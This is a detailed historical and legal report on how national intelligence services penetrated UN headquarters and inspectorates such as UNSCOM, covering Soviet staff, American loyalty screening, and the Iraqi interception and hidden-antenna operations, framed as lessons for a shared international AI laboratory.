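# How national intelligence services have penetrated UN inspectorates and UN headquarters, and what this means for a shared AI laboratory

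## The rules that protect international bodies from national intelligence services

Governments spy on one another and on the international organisations they have founded together, including the United Nations and the bodies that verify arms control treaties. Since 1945, national intelligence services have placed officers on the UN's staff, intercepted its communications and used weapons inspections as cover for their own operations. The best-documented cases concern UN headquarters and three inspectorates, which are international bodies that check on site whether states keep their arms control obligations. The three are the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which oversaw the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In this report, penetration means a national intelligence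 service's access to such a body's people, equipment, communications or files beyond what the body has agreed to. This history also matters for proposals to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence in one international laboratory, because the laboratory's own members would have reason to steal its secrets.

### What the treaties protect

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits member states "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". The rule covers officials on secondment, meaning on loan from a government, as the standards of conduct of the ITU (2017), the UN's telecommunications agency, make clear. UN staff have long sworn an oath in much the same words as Article 100. In Inter Press Service's *UN Staff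 Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026), Samir Sanbar, a former head of the UN's public information department, recalled taking the oath but said he was not clear whether the UN still requires it, now that several former government officials have joined the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff.

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the organisation the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes in every member state, and gives its officials those they need to work independently. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations sets out the details. Section 3 makes UN premises inviolable, and immune from search and "any other form of interference" by a government. Section 4 makes the UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, inviolable wherever they are. Section 22 also protects the papers of experts on mission, people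 who carry out a task for the UN without joining its staff, as many weapons inspectors have done.

The wording on communications is less explicit. Section 9 bans censorship of the UN's official correspondence and entitles the UN to priorities, rates and taxes as favourable as those any foreign government gets. Section 10 adds the right to use codes and sealed bags. Neither section describes telephone calls as inviolable, and this omission matters for the legal dispute described below.

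The third text is the 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the UN and the United States, its host state (the country where an international body has its premises). American officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter the headquarters district in New York on official business, and the resident envoys of member states have diplomatic privileges. Much of the UN's legal protection in the United States came from this agreement for more than two decades, because the United States did not join the 1946 Convention until 1970.

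### What the UN can do when a state breaks the rules

The UN has little legal recourse when a member state spies on it. Under Section 30 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a dispute between the UN and a member goes to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which both sides agree in advance to accept as decisive. The Secretary-General cannot request the opinion; the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised organ must do so, and the accused state may well have a vote there, or a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union and China also joined the Convention with reservations to Section 30. The Headquarters Agreement between the UN and the United States has a separate arbitration clause, which the UN invoked in 1988 when the United States tried to close the Palestinian mission in New York. None of the Court's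 advisory opinions concerns espionage against the UN.

An international organisation that is spied on can only protest, improve its security or dismiss staff. Its host state is in a stronger position because it can expel foreigners it catches spying.

### Whether spying on the UN is unlawful

International lawyers have never settled whether peacetime espionage is in itself illegal. No general treaty forbids it and nearly every state that can spy does, so some lawyers conclude that international law leaves it unregulated. Others hold that spying carried out on another state's territory infringes that state's sovereignty. *Absolute Friends* (Terry, 2015), an article on American espionage against Germany, reviews this debate. The general question matters less for the UN, because states have made specific promises that apply to it, including a promise to treat its archives as inviolable. A state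 that secretly copies a UN file breaks that promise, whether or not espionage in general is illegal.

Long practice has not released states from their promise not to bug international bodies, though arguing that it has is their one remaining defence. *Diplomatic and consular law*, a paper from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, rejects the same argument for embassy archives, and its reasoning also applies to international bodies. Practice changes the law only if states act in the belief that they have a right to. States that spy offer no legal justification, and the victims regularly condemn the spying.

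Governments' public statements fit that account. When a peer asked in March 2004 whether such rules bound the British government, Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament that Britain had to comply with both the 1946 Convention and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty protecting embassies and envoys. She claimed no exception for intelligence work. In Inter Press Service's *U.N. a Playground for Spies of all Political Stripes* (2010), an Asian diplomat said that any spying on the UN would violate three treaties, including the 1946 Convention and the Headquarters Agreement. No government seems to have argued otherwise in public, which is significant because several had occasion to.

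The legal case against spying is strong for premises and files and weaker for intercepted calls. *Alleged Monitoring of United Nations Telephone Calls*, a note from the American Society of International Law, sets out one way to close the gap. Section 19 of the 1946 Convention gives the Secretary-General and all Assistant Secretaries-General the privileges of diplomatic envoys, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention makes a mission's official correspondence inviolable. On that reading, tapping the Secretary-General's line is a plain breach. A junior official's calls are protected only if the words "any other form of interference" in Section 3 cover interception, and a lawyer for the eavesdroppers would argue that they cover only physical interference with the building. Article 27 also obliges the receiving state, where the mission sits, to protect free communication, so an agency that intercepts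 the same call from another continent could argue that it had no such duty. These points are arguable, and no court has ruled on them.

### Why inspectorates need national intelligence

The inspected state usually begins by declaring its sites and stocks, and inspectors then count, sample, seal and film what is on the list. This method works poorly against a site that the state has left off. Finding one takes overhead photographs, an informant or intercepted messages, and inspectorates have no spy satellites, agents or codebreakers. They can now buy commercial satellite pictures, which narrows the gap somewhat, but they depend on their member states for the rest. In February 1993 the IAEA's board looked at American satellite photographs of the North Korean nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and then called for access to two sites there that North Korea had not declared.

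The usual safeguard is the one-way rule, under which an inspectorate may receive intelligence from governments but gives none in return. The rule is hard to keep because analysts who tell inspectors where to look want to know what the inspectors found. One of their reasons is legitimate, since they need the findings to judge whether their sources are reliable.

### Five routes of access

An intelligence service can get into an international body in five ways.

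1. Loaned staff work for the body while a government still employs or pays them. Anatoliy Andreyev, a Soviet intelligence officer, worked as a UN librarian in the 1970s, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985).
2. Supplied equipment is hardware or software that a government gives to the body and often installs and maintains itself. American press reports of 1999 described listening antennas that US intelligence had hidden in UNSCOM's camera network in Iraq.
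3. Outsourced analysis means that a national agency processes the body's raw material and decides what to send back. UNSCOM recorded Iraqi communications and relied on national agencies to decipher them.
4. Outside interception is tapping or hacking without help from inside. Der Spiegel reported in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had decrypted the UN's internal video conferences, a report to which a UN spokesman responded, in NDTV's account, by invoking the inviolability of international organisations.
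5. Disclosure by officials is information that the body's own staff pass to a government, with or without permission. Soviet staff at the UN gave internal budget information to the Soviet delegate on the General Assembly's budget committee, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also reported.

The treaties cover some of these routes better than others. Article 100 addresses loaned staff who take orders from home and officials who disclose information they should not. The 1946 Convention addresses intrusion from outside. Neither text fits supplied equipment or outsourced analysis well, because the international body consents to both, and any breach would lie in what the government does beyond that consent.

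### Soviet officers in the Secretariat

The longest test of Article 100 came from staff on loan from governments. In 1957, after twenty new members had joined, the General Assembly asked for more fixed-term contracts, under which governments lend officials to the UN for a set number of years. It wanted a fairer spread of nationalities. The contracts suited the Soviet system, under which citizens could not apply to the UN on their own. Soviet intelligence services were already learning to use that system.

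The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the fullest description of this system in May 1985. Moscow nominated the candidates, and the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved each one. The KGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service, staffed and controlled the UN information office in Moscow that handled the applications. If a candidate was an intelligence officer, the forms contained an invented career. Successful candidates checked in at the Soviet mission before reporting to the UN, and the mission then instructed, supervised and evaluated them. They also handed the mission their entire UN salaries and got back the pay of a Soviet diplomat of equal rank plus ten per cent. These kickbacks came to an estimated 20 million dollars a year. Other member states paid ninety per cent of the salaries, so they were in effect subsidising Soviet diplomacy and espionage.

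A UN post was better cover than a diplomatic one. Secretariat staff were exempt from the travel limits on Soviet diplomats, and their UN identification did not show their nationality. Andreyev, the librarian, met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference on Long Island in 1973. He swapped unclassified papers with him for a year, then offered money for classified ones. Kirill Chekotillo, an officer of the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), toured American research institutes posing as a German who worked for the UN on the law of the sea. Inside the organisation, the KGB had access to some UN coded cables and sent copies to Moscow. It also took a keen interest in the personnel office, where Soviet staff used records that could indicate money troubles, weaknesses of character and disputes at work to pick out people who might be recruited.

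The number of spies among the staff is much less certain than how the system worked. The committee's text gives a total of 800 Soviets in the UN system, but its table for 1984 gives 773, of whom 469 worked for the UN proper and 69 for the IAEA. The committee estimated that "approximately one-fourth" of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. In the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985), Senator William Roth turned this into 200 spies out of 800, but a quarter of the 469 is about 117. According to a Heritage Foundation paper, the FBI estimated that about 30 per cent of Soviet UN employees were KGB officers. The named cases deserve more trust than these estimates, none of which comes with a method. The Senate report was also written by US intelligence agencies, and it appeared while Roth was asking Congress to restrict the travel of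 Soviet UN staff.

Arkady Shevchenko, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for political and Security Council affairs, was the highest Soviet official in the Secretariat until he defected in April 1978. His memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) describes a Secretariat in which Soviet officials, himself included, served their own government first and KGB officers used UN posts as cover. As a defector he had reasons to please his hosts, but his account agrees with the Senate report on the main points. For more than two years before he defected, he also passed secrets to the CIA, so the Soviet and American governments were using one of the UN's most senior officials at the same time.

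The United States responded with its own powers as host country. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* records that Congress extended the travel limits to Secretariat staff from the Soviet bloc, and that the State Department ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170 over two years. The UN regarded limits on its own staff as a breach of the 1947 agreement.

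### The Yakimetz case

In *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987), the International Court of Justice considered the case of an official on loan to the UN who had tried to leave his government's service. Vladimir Yakimetz had worked for the UN since 1977, first as a reviser of Russian translations and then as a programme officer. His last contract, which ran to 26 December 1983, described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet positions. The UN barred him from its premises. His superior wanted to keep him, and a General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years of good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a career post, but the Secretary-General's office let the contract lapse. The New York Times quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that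 Soviet consent was essential and that the Soviets had refused it.

Yakimetz lost before the UN Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes, and the Court left that judgment standing. It found, by eleven votes to three, no error on any question of Charter law. The majority accepted the Secretary-General's claim that he had given the matter reasonable consideration. Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen dissented. Schwebel thought the claim fanciful and argued that the Secretary-General had let Soviet consent decide the matter, ceding to a government a responsibility that Article 100 reserves to him. Schwebel's reading fits the letters and press statements better, though the majority was reviewing the tribunal's judgment for legal error, not retrying the case.

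Yakimetz also complained that a government had put pressure on the Secretary-General, contrary to the second half of Article 100. The Court saw no evidence of this, and added that even with evidence the Tribunal could not properly have made a finding against a member state. A UN employee can therefore bring a case against the UN, but has nowhere to take a complaint that a government put pressure on it.

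### American loyalty screening

Since 1953, the United States had also put pressure on the Secretariat by vetting its American staff. A commission of jurists had advised the Secretary-General not to employ Americans whom he had reasonable grounds to believe were engaged, or likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. President Truman then set up a procedure to give the Secretary-General information about such people. Under the Office of the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 10422* (1953), which includes later amendments, the UN sends the US government the name of each American it employs or considers employing. Officials check FBI files and, where appropriate, those of military intelligence and other agencies. If they find derogatory information, the FBI carries out a full field investigation, and a Loyalty Board offers the person a hearing and sends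 the Secretary-General an advisory opinion.

The Board's test was wider than the one the jurists had proposed. The Board considered whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government, and it could count advocacy of revolution as evidence. The State Department's *Circular airgram* (1953) nonetheless told American diplomats that the order did not fundamentally change policy on the selection of US personnel.

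The Secretary-General remained formally free to ignore the opinion. The World Health Organization (WHO), which had agreed to the same procedure, was stricter in practice, as the facts in the First Circuit's *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984) show. David Ozonoff, a public health expert, sought a six-month appointment there in 1970. The FBI and the State Department investigated him for several months before clearing him. When he applied again, the WHO would not proceed until he had submitted to a new check. It apparently had no such arrangement with any other country.

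The American and Soviet systems both gave a government's security services a say in who served the UN, which Article 100 was meant to prevent. The American system screened staff rather than planting officers, and its procedure was public and allowed a hearing, while the Soviet procedure was secret and allowed none.

The UN's courts gave dismissed American staff some protection. During the loyalty campaign, the Secretary-General dismissed staff who refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions, and the Administrative Tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of them. The United States opposed payment. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to honour such awards, and in 1954 the Court answered that the Assembly could not.

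The screening went on for three decades, until American judges stopped it. In Ozonoff's case the appeals court held that the order, as applied to applicants to the World Health Organization, violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986) a federal district court in Pennsylvania went further and held the order unconstitutional. According to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, a note on the decision, the court also forbade the government to advise any international organisation on the loyalty of any American citizen. Both courts relied on the rights of Americans under the US Constitution, not on Article 100.

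## The listening operation that UNSCOM approved in Iraq

UNSCOM began as part of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in force until it did. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Robert Gallucci* (1998), Gallucci, a State Department official, recalled helping to draft the resolution, which he said was written in Washington. Later in April 1991 he became UNSCOM's deputy chairman under Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat. Every later deputy was also an American. Ekeus led UNSCOM until July 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over.

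UNSCOM had no budget of its own. According to Responsible Statecraft (2023), member states paid its staff's salaries, and it reported to the Security Council, not to the Secretary-General. At first, its staff didn't even have maps of Iraq.

Much of what outsiders know about UNSCOM's dealings with intelligence services comes from two Americans who worked there. Scott Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer, joined in September 1991 to set up a unit that received and assessed information from governments. Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) is a long interview he gave two months after he resigned in anger. Charles Duelfer came from the State Department in 1993 and served as deputy chairman until UNSCOM closed. His account is in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). Ritter had quarrelled with the US government, where Duelfer had made his career, so their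 accounts deserve some trust where they agree.

### What governments supplied

From August 1991 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Iraq for UNSCOM. UNSCOM chose the targets and sent its list through the State Department to the Pentagon. The film went to Washington, where American analysts studied it and sent back prints and written reports. The flights cost the United States about seven million dollars a year, by Duelfer's estimate, and UNSCOM paid nothing. UNSCOM later brought in photo interpreters from other countries and obtained the rolls of film, so it could check the American analysis against its own.

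Other governments helped too. Ekeus wrote to the UN's members in 1991 to ask what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and Ritter believed that about 35 replied. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway in Bahrain, where inspection teams assembled. Its staff briefed teams before they entered Iraq, sometimes with satellite pictures only hours old, and helped to debrief them when they came out. Governments analysed the debriefings in their capitals and sent their conclusions to UNSCOM. At first the Americans at Gateway showed satellite pictures only to American inspectors. They dropped this restriction after UNSCOM staff threatened to stop using Gateway.

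American officials also came close to directing the early inspections. They would propose a site based on a satellite picture, along with the size and make-up of the team. Ritter said they were "running the show, almost". From 1992 UNSCOM insisted on assessing the information itself and deciding when to inspect.

Intelligence helped the inspectors find evidence. In September 1991 a team led by the American inspector David Kay found an archive on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Iraqi guards kept the team in the car park for four nights, but that it left with 25,000 pages of documents. Kay said in Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he doubted he would have found anything in Iraq without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

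### Inspectors who reported home

UNSCOM asked governments for named experts or for people with particular skills, such as missile engineers, linguists and bomb disposal specialists. Many came from military or intelligence services, where such people work. Each signed an agreement to take no instructions from outside UNSCOM and to share nothing without the chairman's permission.

The agreement did not hold. Duelfer told the interviewer that "a lot" of UNSCOM's information went back to governments through their nationals. Ritter said that every inspector on loan from a government gave it a private debriefing. Ekeus tried to limit the practice by approving contacts that governments told him about in advance, a policy Ritter came to think naive. According to Ritter, some of the information also reached Iraq, because Russian diplomats in Baghdad questioned the Russian inspectors and then briefed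 Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister.

Iraq also had informants. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and met Ekeus there. He demanded that UNSCOM's Syrian interpreter leave the room, and explained afterwards that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator on UNSCOM's staff. Duelfer was unsure whether the interpreter and the translator were the same man, but he later concluded that Iraq was paying another person on the UN payroll.

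Duelfer concluded that loaned staff were easier to discipline than UN employees, contrary to the usual advice to avoid them. If an inspector on loan leaked, UNSCOM could telephone his government and have him home in two days. Dismissing a UN employee meant proving the leak in a staff appeal, where UNSCOM could hardly call an Iraqi defector as its witness. The point is fair, but recalling an inspector helps only when he leaks to somebody other than the government that lent him.

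### The Israeli connection

UNSCOM avoided contact with Israel for three years because Ekeus thought it would be politically ruinous if discovered. Israel sent information to Washington, hoping it would reach the inspectors, but little of it did. According to Ritter, American rules forbade passing on another country's intelligence unless American sources could confirm it.

Israeli military intelligence then approached UNSCOM directly. Duelfer dated the first meeting to March 1994, in a small hotel near UN headquarters. The Israelis handed over papers, which UNSCOM's scientists searched for chemical formulas and missile data, while Ritter noticed that the papers described how Iraq was hiding things and which security services were doing it.

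In October 1994 Ekeus let Ritter go to Israel with a Russian colleague, Nikita Smidovich, and a German one, Norbert Reinecke. Ritter remembered Ekeus saying, "If this gets out, we're dead." Ritter made a request to Uri Saguy, the head of Israeli military intelligence, and four years later Ritter still would not describe it. In December Saguy turned part of it down as too dangerous for both sides, but agreed to help plan inspections. His officers needed something to justify the arrangement to the politicians they answered to, and Ritter suggested the U-2 film. He would bring it to Israel, Israeli photo interpreters would go over it with him, and their colleagues could add what they knew from other sources.

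The work began in July 1995. By then Ritter had left the Marines, and the Pentagon was paying for his post at UNSCOM. The Israelis had insisted that he run the project, so he became UNSCOM's link to Israeli intelligence.

Israeli analysts helped UNSCOM map the Iraqi security services and taught it methods for tracking moving targets. They also passed on tips, including one in late 1995 that Iraq had dumped missile parts in the Tigris. Divers working for UNSCOM brought up dozens of Russian-made gyroscopes. In return, Israel got to see American aerial photographs of Iraq, as Barton Gellman of the Washington Post pointed out in the Frontline documentary. Israel also learned what UNSCOM was looking for from the questions the inspectors asked.

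This exchange departed from the one-way rule, but Washington had agreed to it. In a longer interview published as Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said that UNSCOM had asked the US government for written approval before every trip, and that the government had given it and supplied the film. Some American officials still opposed the arrangement, and Ritter thought they disliked losing control of what UNSCOM knew.

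### Scanners in the inspectors' luggage

Kamel's defection made Ekeus willing to go further. Two months earlier, UNSCOM had sent the Security Council a fairly favourable report on Iraq. After Kamel left, Iraq handed over a mass of documents it had withheld, and gaps in them persuaded UNSCOM that Iraq was hiding more. UNSCOM therefore began to investigate the concealment itself, in an operation code-named Shake the Tree. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a sensitive site, a U-2 would photograph any vehicles that left, and people on the ground would note who picked up a radio and when.

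Radio interception was the most secret part of this. The fullest account is a Washington Post report of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas copied to a mailing list of campaigners against the sanctions in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*. On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter proposed that Israeli intelligence provide commercial scanners that could receive all frequencies, and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved what he called "special collection missions", which began in January 1996. The inspectors first worked out which frequencies the Iraqi security services used, then recorded the traffic. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, where government analysts decoded and translated them.

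The Post described the equipment as off-the-shelf, while Frontline's narrator said that the CIA had provided it. They may both be right, since the CIA could have bought commercial scanners.

The recordings included orders to hide material and warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. Inspectors needed these warnings within minutes, but by the time an analyst in another country had decoded one, the site was empty. UNSCOM did learn from the recordings how the concealment worked, including which services ran it and how they passed on orders.

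UNSCOM could make the recordings but not read them. In September 1996 Ekeus gave John Deutch, the director of the CIA, a memo about the three missions carried out since January. He wrote that UNSCOM "has been denied access to the data collected by these missions". Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in the Post. It is among the best evidence on the affair, because Ekeus had authorised the missions and wrote it at the time, for a reader who knew the facts. It also shows that the Americans were withholding results long before they took over the operation.

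### Bodyguards who hid weapons

Saddam Hussein had assigned the services that protected him, chiefly the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, to hide his weapons as well. They used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who could follow their messages about moving missile parts could also follow those about guarding Saddam, and the US government wanted him removed from power.

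Anyone listening to these frequencies had to record both kinds of message. Whoever decoded the recordings then had to separate the two, and UNSCOM depended on intelligence agencies for the decoding. Ekeus said he had told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein.

American officials argued that any extra information was a bonus, and that Iraq had only itself to blame for using the same men for both jobs. This is a reasonable defence of the recording but a weaker one of what happened next, since Iraq's choice of guards did not oblige Washington to keep the extra information for its own purposes.

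An inspection in June 1996 shows how dangerous the overlap was. UNSCOM sent a team to sites of the Special Republican Guard while the United States was backing a coup that relied on officers from the same force. According to Ritter, nine members of the team came from the CIA's covert action branch and worked on planning, communications and supplies. Ekeus knew that UNSCOM was using CIA people. Iraq had already penetrated the plot, and one Iraqi official told Ritter that the inspection was serving it. Ritter protested at the time. He later said he had no direct evidence that the nine did anything except UNSCOM's work, but he could see why Iraq suspected otherwise.

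### The American takeover of March 1998

In March 1998 the United States took control of the interception. American officials said Ekeus and Butler had worried about what would happen to inspectors if Iraqi soldiers caught them with the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw because it wanted all the intelligence for itself. Both explanations could be true, and the danger to the inspectors was real. In September 1997 an Iraqi officer pointed a pistol at Ritter's head when his convoy drove towards a Special Security Organization building at night.

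Automated receivers replaced the portable scanners. They relayed the traffic to a satellite link in a neighbouring country, which sent it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, at Fort Meade in Maryland. According to the Post, the receivers followed only the frequencies that interested the NSA. This weakens the claim that intelligence on anything beyond weapons was a by-product. UNSCOM's own inspectors had done the recording in 1996 and 1997, but now an American agency decided what to listen to.

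UNSCOM also got less back from the NSA, which returned partial transcripts, than from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which had returned complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials believed that the NSA also worked slowly on purpose, to avoid revealing how good the system was. The US government allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the material, so Ritter, who had thought up the operation and best understood what the messages meant, lost his access.

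American officials maintained that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work. UNSCOM could not check this, and at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to Fort Meade to look at the raw material. Such a visit proves little, because visitors who see only what their hosts show them cannot tell what is missing from months of foreign radio traffic.

How much of this counts as penetration depends on the period. UNSCOM's chairman authorised the recordings made in 1996 and 1997, and the plan included sending the tapes abroad for decoding. Refusing UNSCOM the results, and keeping part of them for a campaign against the Iraqi government, went beyond what he had agreed to. Butler said that during his own time as chairman he never approved help that served a member state's "unilateral purposes". If that is true, the Americans exceeded his consent too.

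### What officials admitted in January 1999

On 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British air and missile strikes on Iraq, Gellman reported in the Post that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The Post had known many of the details since the autumn but had withheld them at the US government's request. Gellman's sources were unnamed confidants of Annan. Some admitted they had a motive, because Annan wanted Butler to resign in favour of someone Iraq might accept.

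American officials changed their position within two days. At first the CIA, the State Department and the White House declined to comment. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that on the day the story appeared, officials conceded that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors as a by-product. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to gather information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". His denial covered the purpose of the operation but not what the United States did with the results. A day later officials confirmed the interception, including the receivers and the NSA's role, and said that Washington had kept some of the material.

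There is little reason to doubt these admissions, because they contradicted what the same government had been saying until then. Officials also said that UNSCOM had received everything it needed and that the rest had been of little value against Saddam Hussein. There is more reason to doubt these reassurances, because they suited the government and nobody outside it could test them.

American officials named Butler as one of two people at UNSCOM who received the intercepts, which is hard to reconcile with his denials. He told reporters, "We have never conducted spying for anybody," a statement he could defend by calling the interception disarmament work. But two accounts say that Annan asked him privately in December whether the reports of eavesdropping were true, and that he denied them. UN officials also said he had told one of Annan's aides that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover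 of inspections. Either Butler drew a fine distinction between eavesdropping and the operation he had accepted, or one of these accounts is wrong.

Annan's spokesman said that Annan had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence, although newspapers were describing his evidence that same day. One adviser had told Gellman that Annan preferred to let the press report the matter and avoid a direct clash with the United States, the UN's most powerful member.

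Ekeus never denied his part in the listening operation. When Frontline's interviewer suggested that he had run an international intelligence operation, he agreed, though he preferred the term "information gathering". But he condemned a separate CIA operation that hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera network without UNSCOM's approval.

Ritter's statements also need to be read with some care. In October 1998 the Yale interviewer asked him about a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that Israel had helped UNSCOM break a code. Ritter replied that he had been speaking in metaphors and that his remark had nothing to do with cryptography. Ten weeks later the Post reported that Israeli analysts decoded the recordings. Ritter was presumably protecting a secret, as he had said he would, but his answer shows that a participant's denial is weak evidence while an operation remains secret.

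### The claim about the December 1998 strikes

The most serious allegation was that the United States used UNSCOM's material to choose targets for its air strikes of 16 to 19 December 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traced this allegation to the newspaper reports of 6 January, which relied on sources in Annan's office. No American official confirmed it.

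Ritter argued to Frontline that information from inspections had been used to choose bombing targets. Pentagon briefers had shown a photograph of a Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit. The bombs had hit the spots where the commander and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards slept, and Ritter said that only people who had been inside, as his inspectors had, could have known where those were. Butler strongly doubted the claim. He said the United States had a vast range of sources and would not have relied on any single one for something as serious as targeting.

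Ritter's argument, even if right, concerns what inspectors saw on a visit, not what the scanners picked up. The information could have reached Washington through debriefings, which both he and Duelfer described as routine, so the allegation is plausible. It remains unproven because Ritter's claim that the information could only have come from his team is a guess. He had left UNSCOM four months before the strikes and could not know what other sources the Pentagon had.

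### The inquiry into Ritter and his resignation

While Ritter was running the Israeli project, the FBI opened an espionage inquiry into whether he had improperly given Israel classified information. His marriage to a Russian who had worked as a government translator had already caused him trouble with the American security services. Officials later cited the marriage and the inquiry as reasons for denying him the intercepts in 1998. They feared that Saddam Hussein would use news of the inquiry as propaganda against UNSCOM.

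Ritter answered that his superiors had authorised everything he did. He told Frontline that Butler and the American government had both approved his work, and that the government had supplied the film he took to Israel. "How dare you investigate me for something you've approved of," he said. He believed that the inquiry was part of a turf war, and that agencies which resented UNSCOM's independence wanted to wreck the Israeli link by discrediting him, since he ran it. If the written approvals for the trips are as he described them, they would answer the charge about the film, but not settle whether he told the Israelis anything more.

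Ritter resigned in August 1998, after Butler postponed an inspection of the Ba'ath Party's headquarters in Baghdad. In a Senate hearing on 3 September, he said that the Security Council and the United States were failing to enforce their own resolutions. He also complained that Washington had cut off intelligence that UNSCOM needed. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. Butler said that some of Ritter's plans would have failed and harmed UNSCOM politically, and that Ritter had grown tired of being refused.

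Ritter said he had meant to keep the intelligence operations secret after he left, but changed his mind when the Pentagon released information about the FBI inquiry. His disclosures dismayed his former colleagues. Kay, who had called UNSCOM's reliance on intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil", thought Ritter had drawn attention away from Iraq's conduct and helped to end UNSCOM.

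## The antennas hidden in UNSCOM's camera network

In February 1999 Ritter still insisted that American spies could not have worked in Baghdad under UNSCOM's cover without his knowledge. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) quoted veteran intelligence officers who thought he probably would not have known. Days later, on 2 March, Gellman (1999) described such an operation in the Washington Post. His sources said that for three years the United States had used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to the Iraqi army without telling either UNSCOM chairman.

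Springer wrote in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the scanner operation Ekeus had approved, the new one was unknown to UNSCOM and produced information unrelated to forbidden weapons.

### How the camera network worked

Besides searching for old weapons, UNSCOM watched Iraqi factories and laboratories to check that Iraq did not start making new ones. Security Council Resolution 715 required this monitoring, with no end date, and Iraq accepted it in late 1993. Inspectors visited the sites, took air samples and left cameras running.

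The camera network, called the remote monitoring system, began in May 1993. By Gellman's count, it grew to cover more than 300 arms installations and research facilities. At first, equipment at each site recorded video and logs of electricity use on magnetic tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Relay stations along the way strengthened each signal and passed it on, so inspectors could watch distant sites almost as events happened.

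Other descriptions of the network differ somewhat from this one. According to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), the CIA told Congress that the UN had installed the system in 1995, with 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological weapons plants. In his Yale-UN Oral History interview, Duelfer recalled that there were cameras with radio transmitters as early as 1994. Gellman's figure of 300 may include every site under some form of monitoring, and the radios of 1994 may have covered only short distances. A smaller network would have needed fewer relay stations, leaving fewer places to hide an antenna.

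### Why American intelligence wanted the relay stations

Iraqi commanders used microwave links to talk to their infantry and armoured units. Microwave towers, typically on hilltops, send a narrow beam from one to the next and need a clear line of sight between them. Aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting the beam because they are rarely in its path. A receiver on the ground near a tower has a better chance. A former NSA employee told Vest and Madsen that satellites also take in signals from so wide an area that finding the right one is hard, and that a weak signal may not reach them at all.

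UNSCOM's relay stations let the United States put receivers close to Iraqi military communications. Gellman's sources said that the American technicians who installed and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, and that they had built antennas into the stations to intercept microwave signals. According to the sources, some of these antennas were near important junctions of the Iraqi military network, and the Americans had also rigged UNSCOM's office space.

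The antennas picked up a large volume of ordinary military communications, which were valuable to American military planners but almost useless to UNSCOM. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps. If the account is true, this was a clear case of penetration through supplied equipment, because UNSCOM had agreed to the relay stations but not to the antennas inside them.

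### The engineer and the colonel

The system's main designer was an American military intelligence operative. He and his team made repeated trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996, officially for maintenance, starting six months before the relays came into use. At least two other technicians whom the US government lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service.

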